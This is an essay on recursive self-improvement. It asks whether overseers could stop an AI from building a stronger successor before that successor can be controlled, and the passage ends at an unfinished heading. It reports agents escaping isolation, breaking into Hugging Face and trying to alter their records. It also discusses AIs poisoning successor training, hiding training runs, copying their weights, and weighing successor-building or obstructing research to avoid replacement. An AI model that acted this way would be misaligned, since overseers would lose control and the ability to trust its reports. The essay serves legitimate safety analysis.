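# Could a capable AI be stopped from building a stronger successor before anyone can control it?

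## What does the argument say?

Some AI safety researchers argue that once an AI system can build a successor stronger than itself, nothing weaker than that successor can reliably stop it from being built. If they are right, people have to work out how to control such successors before any AI system can build one.

In this argument, a successor is an AI system built wholly or largely by an earlier one, whether it is a new model or a retrained version of the old one. Stronger means better at the tasks that decide the outcome, above all AI research, planning and acting in the world. When each system in a series builds a more capable one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, compared it to a family tree. In his comparison, someone asks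 an AI for a better AI, its child, and then asks the child for a child. After a few generations, the descendants may differ a good deal from the ancestor that people knew.

For about half a century, AI that builds stronger AI was an idea discussed by futurists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that companies now pursue it openly and that AI systems already write most of the code at the firms that make them. The paper has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

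### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. To make one, researchers first look for better algorithms, data and training methods and test them in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the next stages. Developers collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed the data to a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples or by rewarding good answers, alternating this with tests until the model does what they want. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as memory and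 web browsing, and put it to use, often inside the company before anyone outside sees it.

Weights are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and a developer who has published the weights cannot take them back. Compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model, is harder to obtain. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI that tried to build a successor this way would need a lot of hardware that somebody owns and could switch off.

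Post-training needs less compute than pre-training, and Chan and colleagues mention that developers might improve one model this way repeatedly instead of starting over, though it is unclear how far that can go. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of a more powerful one, can need even less compute. But it requires that the more powerful model already exist, so it helps other people catch up with the strongest model and doesn't by itself produce a stronger one.

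### Alignment and control

Alignment means an AI system has the goals its makers intend. Control means people can direct, correct or shut down the system, whatever its goals are. Either is possible without the other. A model with exactly the intended goals would be aligned but out of control if it ran on so many machines that nobody could turn it off. A misaligned model running on one isolated computer is under control as long as a technician beside it can pull the plug, stays alert and isn't persuaded to leave it running.

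People would need control much less if they could be certain of alignment, but they can't be yet. One reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It judges that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities for that but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

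Humans could also sign off on every stage of a successor's construction without controlling the process. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives the example of a judge who must decide on bail and sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". The judge might never overrule it. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar kind of case, people will find it even harder to contradict a superhuman AI that vouches for a more capable one.

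### From Good's machine to the four steps

The argument goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper reprint the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, in a case for ethics students.

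That condition oddly requires people to build the machine first and then learn from it how to control it. But they could safely follow its advice only if they already had it under some control or it already had the right goals. Conitzer raises the same difficulty about a current plan to have AI systems do alignment research. If people hand over all of that research, creating the AI researcher is the last piece of alignment work they do themselves, and they have to get that piece right without the AI's help. Good himself was not pessimistic about this, and he opened his paper with the view that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

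The modern argument has four steps.

1. Capability: some AI will be able to build a stronger successor with little human help.
2. Drive: it will do so, because its own goals favour it or because people tell it to.
3. Speed: the successor will be ready before people can control it.
4. Prevention: no weaker party can stop this.

The conclusion is that people must work out how to control AI before step 1 comes true. The argument depends on all four steps, so someone who rejects the conclusion needs to show only that one of them is false.

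"Little human help" in step 1 is vague. At a 2026 meeting on when it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement, Conitzer's working group soon had to clarify what it meant by the term. Does it count if people still do some of the work, or if they only supply hardware and approve proposals? A useful test for this argument is whether the people involved could stop the project by withholding their part. Engineers whose skill the AI depends on could stop it by walking out, but if the AI needs only their approval, they will probably give it. The word "stronger" matters just as much. When Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, it did so without further help, but the resulting model was far weaker than the AI that trained it.

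On step 2, Good had already noticed a problem three years before his famous paper. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he proposed to teach a machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and he remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with something better. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing. Step 2 doesn't depend on the machine's wishes alone, however. An obedient AI satisfies it as soon as its owners ask for a successor. (Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, which is worth remembering whenever anyone offers a date.)

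Step 3 compares the date when the successor is ready with the date when people can control it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the comparison as a gap,

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for what AI systems can do at time $t$ and $C_{\text{control}}$ for the capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the first quantity grows faster than the second. They are careful to add that neither quantity has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap proves nothing alone: the safeguards may still have a margin to spare, while a gap that stays constant may already be too large. So fast progress isn't quite what step 3 is about. It could come true in a slow decade if work on control stalled, and it could fail in a fast year if people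 had done that work earlier.

### The inside version and the outside version

Step 4 mentions a "weaker party" without naming one, and there are two candidates.

In the inside version, the AI is the builder and its own overseers must stop it. An overseer is any person, institution or AI responsible for checking and stopping another system. Suppose a company sets its newest model to work on the next one. The model writes training code and selects data, and only the company's own engineers and monitoring software are there to check and stop it. If the model has goals that nobody intended, it might tamper with the training so that the successor shares them. Chan and colleagues list this among the dangers of automated AI research, and say misaligned systems could "poison" the development of successors.

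In the outside version, someone else builds the successor. Suppose a careful company has a model that is safe, well understood and not very powerful, and decides to go no further. A rival abroad then begins to train something stronger. The careful company's control over its own model doesn't help unless the company or the model can make the rival stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, gave the best-known statement of this version in 2022.

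Some strategists think the leader in AI could stop anyone else from building a stronger system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state or company to develop superintelligent AI could halt all other AI programmes by threat or war. People who hold this view assume that the operators of such an AI would keep it under control. Adherents of another doctrine, the "extinction doctrine", expect roughly the same pace of progress but think the leader would lose control of its own AI, even if it stopped everyone else's.

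Solving one version of the problem can leave the other unsolved. Perfect security inside one laboratory would not restrain a laboratory in another country, and if a treaty closed every laboratory but one, the remaining laboratory would still have to control its own model.

### Why the builder matters more than the successor

Step 4 can sound like the truism that the weaker cannot restrain the stronger. In the Harvard Gazette, Zittrain illustrated it with his dog, who does not want to be left behind when he leaves the house in the morning but has not figured out how to stop him.

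The dog's owner, though, already exists. A system that hasn't been built can't hide, bargain, copy itself, talk a guard into opening a door or resist in any other way. Stopping it from being built requires outmatching its builders, no matter how clever the system would have been.

The need for many chips and months of training makes a project much easier to stop when the builders are people. Suppose a company plans to train a system cleverer than any official in the country, using 100,000 chips over three months. An official with a court order and someone to cut the power can end the project in its first week. The official has to prevail over a company, which officials do fairly often. The need for chips also helps when the builder is an AI confined to one company. That AI may be a better researcher than anyone on the staff, but the staff hand out the chips and hold the passwords, and being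 better at research doesn't necessarily make it better at getting chips against their owner's will.

The fact that the successor is unfinished stops helping once the AI building it outmatches its overseers. If that AI can pass off a training run as routine work, or has copied its weights to rented computers elsewhere, the overseers already face an opponent that can respond to every move they make. Confinement can also fail in less dramatic ways. Chan and colleagues recount how roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The agents were not building a successor, and people did find out, but it had not been safe to rely on their isolation.

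To prevent the second system in a chain of successors, overseers must outmatch the first, and to prevent the third, they must outmatch the second. The first AI that can build something stronger is therefore the weakest builder in the chain, and the overseers' odds get worse from there unless their own means improve as fast. That is a good reason to prepare early. However, the conclusion's deadline, "before step 1", is strictly correct only if the first builder already outmatches people. If it doesn't, they have some time left after step 1, until a builder first outmatches them.

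The argument also depends on what "stronger" means. Connolly and colleagues note that one might define a superintelligent machine as able to outsmart its human minders. Zittrain reports the sceptics' reply that if the problem exists by definition, the argument's conclusion may be hidden in its premises. The sceptics have a point, because if "stronger" just means "able to defeat whoever tries to stop it", step 4 is true but uninformative. If it means better at research, planning and acting in the world, step 4 is a claim about particular builders and overseers that could be false.

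### What the argument does not need

The four steps don't assume that a stronger system would hate people. Zittrain describes the usual worry as one about systems with their own goals and projects, which humans might get in the way of. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more formally that a system might pursue extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action without any hostility, because these can be useful for many different goals. They also stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power. Concluding that a loss of control would lead to human extinction takes a separate argument for why people could neither intervene nor recover.

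The first capable builder has to be good at AI research, but it need not be superhuman at everything. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other kinds of work because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is done inside companies that have unmatched data about it. They also expect that AI systems might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they are in general, which would give society more time to respond. If AI research is one of those narrow fields, step 1 could happen while the builder is still mediocre at deceiving people or acting in the world, and weaker overseers would have the best chance of stopping a builder like that.

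## Can an AI build a stronger successor without people?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a waiting period before each new model may help to build the next. On 30 November 2026 he said that AI could not yet build its successor without human involvement. So the first step of the argument is not yet fully true. But AI systems already do much of the work, and their share has grown quickly. The important questions now are which parts people still do and whether the project would stop if they refused to do them.

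AI can contribute to AI research at three levels. It can assist human researchers who do the work themselves and hand over pieces of it, such as writing a function. It can do most of the work under human direction, where a researcher says what they want and the AI writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. Or it can do all of the work, from deciding what the next model needs to training it.

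*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a finer scale. It lists more than sixty tasks that make up research at a frontier company, such as watching a training run for trouble, and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. At 2 the AI assists. At 3 it collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At 5 it works autonomously, with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective. The list also follows the way humans do AI research today, and an AI could skip some of those tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, or make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

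The "leads" level includes both projects that need people's skill to correct the AI's course and projects that need people only to approve its output. By the test suggested earlier for "little human help", a project that needs only approval already satisfies step 1 for practical purposes, though it would still score a 4.

### The parts of the work

Coding is the part of AI development that AI has automated most. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The 80% figure probably slightly understates how much merged code was not written by people, because other software generated some of the remaining lines. But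 it only measures who wrote the code, and an engineer still says what the code is for and reviews it.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a coding session without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. Another Claude model decides which sessions count as successes. Even taken at face value, 76% is a good rate for an assistant and a poor one for a system working alone. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row and each succeeded independently, the chance of getting through all ten without a correction would be

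$$0.76^{10} \approx 0.06.$$

An AI that notices and repairs its own failures would do better than that, but the calculation helps explain how a system can write nearly all the code and still need a person involved.

Claude is also strong at experiments whose goal somebody else has set. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and says the comparisons between models and with the human are more informative, which seems right. The test also leaves out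 the hardest part of research, which is choosing the goal and how to measure success.

In another experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) had more freedom. They received an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and had to propose hypotheses, test them and share their findings. The score was the share of a gap that they closed,

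$$\text{share} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $P$ is the performance of the strong model under weak supervision, $P_{\text{weak}}$ is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined running time and roughly $18,000 of compute. That is about ten times as many hours as two people work in a week, but the agents did design every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also failed to transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which is a serious limitation for the present question, because a stronger successor to a frontier model would probably be at least that large.

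People remain clearly ahead at coming up with ideas. Anthropic says that large gaps persist when Claude has to choose goals, and it tried to measure the smaller choices researchers make each day. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models only what had happened before, and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human's step or the AI's was better. The best model beat the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. But the human had chosen badly in all of these moments. In 127 others, when the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, and an AI working alone would face both kinds of moment.

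OpenAI's evidence points to the same conclusion. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the text that the company's coding agents produce by type of work, using Epoch AI's categories, and reports that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it. The amount of text is a poor measure of how much planning the agents do, since a decision to abandon a project can take one line. But OpenAI also says that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

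Anthropic argues that an AI may not need good ideas to build something stronger than itself. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Conitzer adds that researchers sometimes stumble on a good idea just by trying many things. This is a reasonable point about step 1, which requires only a stronger successor, not a new kind of AI. But trying many things uses compute, so a builder with poor judgement needs more of it to make the same progress. Anthropic also concedes that more compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher.

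AI does much of the work of selecting training data and some of the work of creating it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys how far a model can gather its own training material. A model can filter existing text, learn from the results of running code or using other tools, or write new examples. In a 2025 project called Craw4LLM, a scoring model chose which web pages to collect. It got more than 95% of the training benefit of an ideal selection while visiting only 21% of the pages. But Yang and colleagues found that using models to select books was largely unexplored. They want a closed loop in which people only start the process, and a model then repeatedly collects data, selects from it, trains on it and evaluates the result. Most of the research they review automates one stage of that loop at a time.

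The large training run is harder to judge from outside. Agents help to keep runs going, and OpenAI says its researchers' use of agents to monitor runs rose notably between January and August 2026. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to fix the problem, giving it little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would normally take two or three days. But at OpenAI, people still decide whether to commit months of the company's compute to one design.

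AI systems now do much of the routine evaluation too, though people still decide what counts as success. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they can merge. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to decide whether its agents succeeded.

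Hardware is the part that AI has taken over least. Agents can help keep a cluster of chips working and in use, a task on Epoch AI's list. But somebody has to sign the contracts for the chips and the electricity, and the companies' measures of research automation don't cover that. So people could still withhold the hardware, provided they understand what the chips are for.

### What the developers report overall

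Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, combines many kinds of work into one figure. Anthropic used its own models to rate the company's AI research on Epoch AI's scale, based on internal records that included Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and collaborated or led in more than 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. Full autonomy would mean identifying a problem, working out what to do, developing and testing a solution, and putting it into use without a person.

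The 26% figure counts work that has crossed a line between two categories, so it doesn't mean "a quarter of the way to full automation". If Claude was doing slightly less than "most" of many tasks in February and slightly more in August, the share would rise sharply even though the models had improved only moderately. The figure could also later reach 100% while people were still correcting Claude's course on every task.

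On 6 September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning an AI that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI reported in the same publication that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the range of four to eight human hours had involved at least one human intervention. That count excludes failed tasks and tasks whose outcome OpenAI couldn't determine, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. The two claims are compatible because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction. The six-month average also lags behind the models' current performance when they improve every few weeks.

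By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was also using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats this as a measure of how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent can get more or less done in eight hours than a person would.

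Both companies chose what to count for all these figures and did the counting themselves. Conitzer thinks some scepticism is healthy, especially when companies may soon sell shares at very high valuations. But he also wonders whether any company would advertise by describing how much damage its product could do. The companies' own caveats make their claims somewhat more credible. Anthropic, for instance, says its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

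Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, used standard economic models to work out what the eightfold figure implies. He concludes that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and only Claude has checked the mathematics. Neither figure shows whether AI progress as a whole has become faster.

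### Evidence from outside the companies

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its staff estimate how long a set of tasks, mostly in software, takes skilled people, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to figures Anthropic quotes, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and it has lately doubled roughly every four months. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR would say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what its present tasks can measure. METR can't be more precise because it has too few long tasks that the model fails. It can therefore no longer tell whether the strongest models' horizons are about 16 hours or much longer, or whether their growth has sped up or slowed.

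If the trend continues, when models could build their successor depends on how long a task that is. If it were equivalent to six months of work for one skilled person, about 1,000 hours, it would be a little over six doublings away from 12 hours, and models would reach it in the spring of 2028. If it were equivalent to six months of work for 500 people, it would take about fifteen doublings, and models would reach it in 2031. Neither date is a forecast, and at both the model would still fail half the time. The answer depends heavily on whether a large project is one enormous task or many small ones that agents can do side by side, which METR's tasks don't measure. Epoch AI similarly complains that the benchmarks behind the horizon leave out work like coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

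*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested that less tidy kind of work by giving agents research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers read the results and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be especially strict when judging work on their own questions. But the result agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI say about their own work, which is that agents can carry out research but can't yet reliably tell what is worth finding. In the experiment where Anthropic's agents closed 97% of the gap, by contrast, the agents could check their progress against a score at every point.

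METR staff saw internal evidence at Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the published text. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, so a lack of data is evidently not the only reason outsiders find it hard to say how far automation has got.

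Staff surveys don't settle the question either. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspects that this was too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

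The most direct test available to someone outside the companies is the one already mentioned, in which Conitzer had an AI train a small language model without giving it any real detail on how to proceed. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated many kinds of changes, apparently with some success. So an AI can already build a language model from start to finish on its own at a tiny scale, which is more than most people would have expected a few years ago. But it had a well-known recipe to follow, and building a model better than today's best would also require better methods or far more compute.

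Conitzer thinks the lack of compute may reassure people worried about what ordinary users could build, but not people worried about the companies, which have stronger internal models and far more chips. He also suggests that a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI to train something more powerful than itself. That is possible, but his test gives no evidence that the AI could find them. Some start-ups are betting that their AIs will find them. One of these, Recursive, describes its staff on its website as pioneers of "safe, self-improving superintelligence", but this description states an ambition and includes no measurement.

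### When might it happen?

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most quoted forecast. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he saw a chance of more than 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Training is only one part of the work, but a month later Clark wrote of systems that could "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors on their own", which covers nearly everything except buying the hardware (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). Anthropic is more cautious in its own timeline, where it dates the stage at which agents build and train models themselves to "20XX?".

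OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes this researcher as working under human supervision, so the company could fully meet its target and still be at the level where AI does most of the work and people direct it.

Other forecasters give much later dates, but for a much harder milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. It defines this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI that could build its successor might still fall short of that standard in other fields, such as law. If AI research is among the first kinds of work to be automated, as Chan and colleagues expect, Clark's date and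 the experts' could both be right. Still, a gap of more than twenty years probably reflects some real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, as well as the difference in definitions.

None of these forecasts is about the moment that matters most for step 1, when people's only remaining work is approving proposals and paying for chips. That could come well before an AI builds a successor with no human involvement. It could also pass without anyone announcing it, because on the scale Anthropic uses, an AI can count as "leading" whether its supervisors approve everything it proposes or have to rescue it twice a day.

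## Would an AI build a successor that it might not control?

An AI might build a stronger successor to pursue its own goals or because its owners ordered it to. Most of the older literature is about the AI's own goals.

### Why almost any goal favours improvement

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless somebody explicitly counteracts the tendency. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. Most things the robot can do help it in one game, but making its own learning faster helps it in every later game, so that change is worth more to it than almost any single move. The same reasoning applies to a system that wants to cure malaria or sell insurance.

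An accidental change to the robot's goals would last just as long. If an update makes it value draughts slightly more, it will spend part of every following year in a way that its present goals would count as a waste. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, to write their goals down clearly and to protect those goals. He allowed for a few odd exceptions. For instance, an AI in a conflict might add revenge to its goals and show its rivals that it had done so, so that they believe its threats.

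He also doubted that people could block self-improvement. If they deny the system access to its own code, getting access becomes another problem for a system that is good at solving problems. If they make it averse to changing its code, it might build other agents to do the work it is averse to doing itself.

This argument is fairly convincing for a system that has a definite goal and chooses actions for their long-term consequences, but not every capable system has to be like that. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the possibility that a highly intelligent system would use its ability to modify itself to replace its goals with easier ones.

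Omohundro's argument also gives the robot a reason to improve itself but also a reason to avoid changing its goals. The robot deals with this conflict by understanding itself in detail before it changes anything. A present-day model can't do that, because whatever goals it has are spread over billions of weights that nobody can read well. The usual way to improve a model is to train it more, which can change its goals along with its abilities.

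### Salib's reply

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, builds a case for optimism on that tension. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the standard reasons for people to fear a stronger AI and applies them to an AI that is thinking of building one. A system can be very capable whatever its goals are. For most goals, it helps to survive and to have more resources. And nobody knows how to give a powerful system exactly the goals they intend. If all this is true, a stronger successor threatens the AI that made it in the same way that it threatens people. The AI would have to solve successor alignment, the problem of giving a stronger successor the goals that it has itself, and until then it would do better not to build one. (Salib says that his talk of an AI's fears and reasons can be read as metaphor. He needs only that such systems behave as if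 they had them.)

Salib thinks the obvious solution, copying the AI's objective into the successor, fails in two ways. An objective function is the formula that scores a model during training. Unlike human values, it is code that can be copied and pasted.

Suppose an AI's formula gives it credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. If it gives a successor the same formula, the successor gets credit only for its own paper clips, and the AI has created a more capable competitor for the world's steel. The AI could avoid this by having both systems share a single score, but that doesn't solve the other problem, which is that a model trained on a formula may not end up with that formula as its goal.

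Salib compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced creatures that care about food and sex. He also describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests. It needed a key for each chest and got a reward only for opening chests. In training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key let it open more chests, and it learned to value the keys themselves. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the available keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

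Now suppose that training an AI to make paper clips has produced one that actually values bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. It trains a successor with the same reward formula. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient than bending them, gets large rewards for it, and comes to value casting. Although the successor does what the formula rewards, the first AI sees it as a powerful machine that wastes metal on casting. The first AI might try to destroy it, and the successor, expecting this, would have reason to attack first.

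To make sure its successor also loved bending, the AI would have to find that goal in its own weights and transfer it. People face the same problem when they try to read a model's goals, and Salib argues that it is roughly as hard for the AI.

Even so, some AIs might build successors, because they don't notice the danger or because they know how to avoid it. Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which three abilities appear in AIs: improving themselves, seeing the risk in doing so, and solving alignment, which here means aligning a successor with the AI that builds it.

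| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves itself at first, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| 2. Self-improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves itself at once, as far as it can | High |
| 3. Seeing the risk, self-improvement, alignment | Holds off until it has solved both other problems | Low |
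| 4. Seeing the risk, alignment, self-improvement | Holds off until it has solved both other problems | Low |
| 5. Alignment, seeing the risk, self-improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can, as far as it can | High |
| 6. Alignment, self-improvement, seeing the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can, as far as it can | High |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because he expects easier abilities to come before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI needs to know only that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs to be better at AI research than the current state of the art. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many ways to build a capable system and only a few that give it the right goals. People show the same pattern. Anyone who has seen a *Terminator* film can understand the worry,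 but only a small number of researchers can advance AI, and none of them has solved alignment.

He is also not very worried about the orderings that look dangerous. If alignment usually came before self-improvement, it would have to be the easier of the two. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon as well.

He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a while once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". People would then have a realistic chance to solve alignment first.

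The economist Joshua Gans had earlier studied the same question with a formal economic model, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. Salib praises the paper but notes its two strong assumptions, that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower models that specialise in gaining power, and that it can't solve alignment. Salib makes neither assumption. He lets the AI solve alignment eventually, so he predicts a plateau and not a permanent stop.

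### Would caution be enough?

An AI might become stronger without making anything that could have different goals. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* lists kinds of self-improvement besides rewriting code, including faster and more plentiful hardware, further learning, outside resources and more AIs. Salib raises problems with some of these. Copies of an AI become rivals if each one's goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", and he expects such goals to be common because training rewards a model for what the model itself does. Large groups also drift from the aims of their members, as corporations do. New hardware would require many steps in the physical world, perhaps even building a chip factory, and people could notice.

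His answer about hardware is good, but his answer about copies is weaker, because OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated, at least for a time, without being asked. A better tool, such as a faster search program, raises no problem for the AI because it has no goals. So an AI that fears successors could still become a much stronger opponent for its overseers without technically building one.

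A more damaging objection uses one of Salib's own premises. He points out that people stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expects this is not choosing between a risky successor and a secure future. Let $p$ be the chance that a successor of its own would share its goals, and $V_{\text{succ}}$ what such a successor would achieve for them. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI stays in use if it builds nothing, and $V_{\text{self}}$ what it would then achieve itself. If its goals gain nothing when either bet fails, it does better to build whenever

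$$p\,V_{\text{succ}} > q\,V_{\text{self}}.$$

Salib's argument gives reasons to think $p$ is small, but $q$ may be small too. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 10% chance of building a loyal successor and a 20% chance of surviving the next product cycle. It should then build the successor if a loyal one would achieve more than twice as much as the AI would if it survived. Building one is a worse bet if a disloyal successor would actively work against the AI's goals, as the caster does by using up the bender's metal, but the developers' next model might do that too.

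Salib sees the threat of replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. That is also possible, and an AI could delay its owners' next model while working on a successor of its own.

Even if nine out of ten AIs hold back, the tenth can still build a successor. Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at making agreements, because they could show one another their code, and that at first there would be very few of them. But he has just argued that an AI can't interpret the weights that hold its real goals. Its rivals can't either, so showing them the weights would prove little. He concedes in a footnote that the method works only if the other AI can understand the relevant code. Whether there will be few AIs also depends on how the industry develops. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) contrasts a story in which one company dominates the American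 race with the state of the field at the start of 2026.

Finally, aligning a successor might be easier for an AI than aligning an AI is for people. People want many things that conflict, and they disagree with one another. An AI with one simple goal, or one that could quickly try out thousands of candidate successors, might have less trouble. Salib doubts that learned goals will be so simple, and the behaviour of current models gives no reason to think that they are. Still, the possibility undermines his reassurance about the dangerous orders, which assumes that if alignment turns out to be easy, people will solve it too. An AI might learn to pass on its own goals while people still can't pass on theirs.

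Salib is probably right that a thoughtful AI would have something to lose by building a successor, but he gives less reason to think it would have more to lose by building than by waiting.

### What could an AI prove about its successor?

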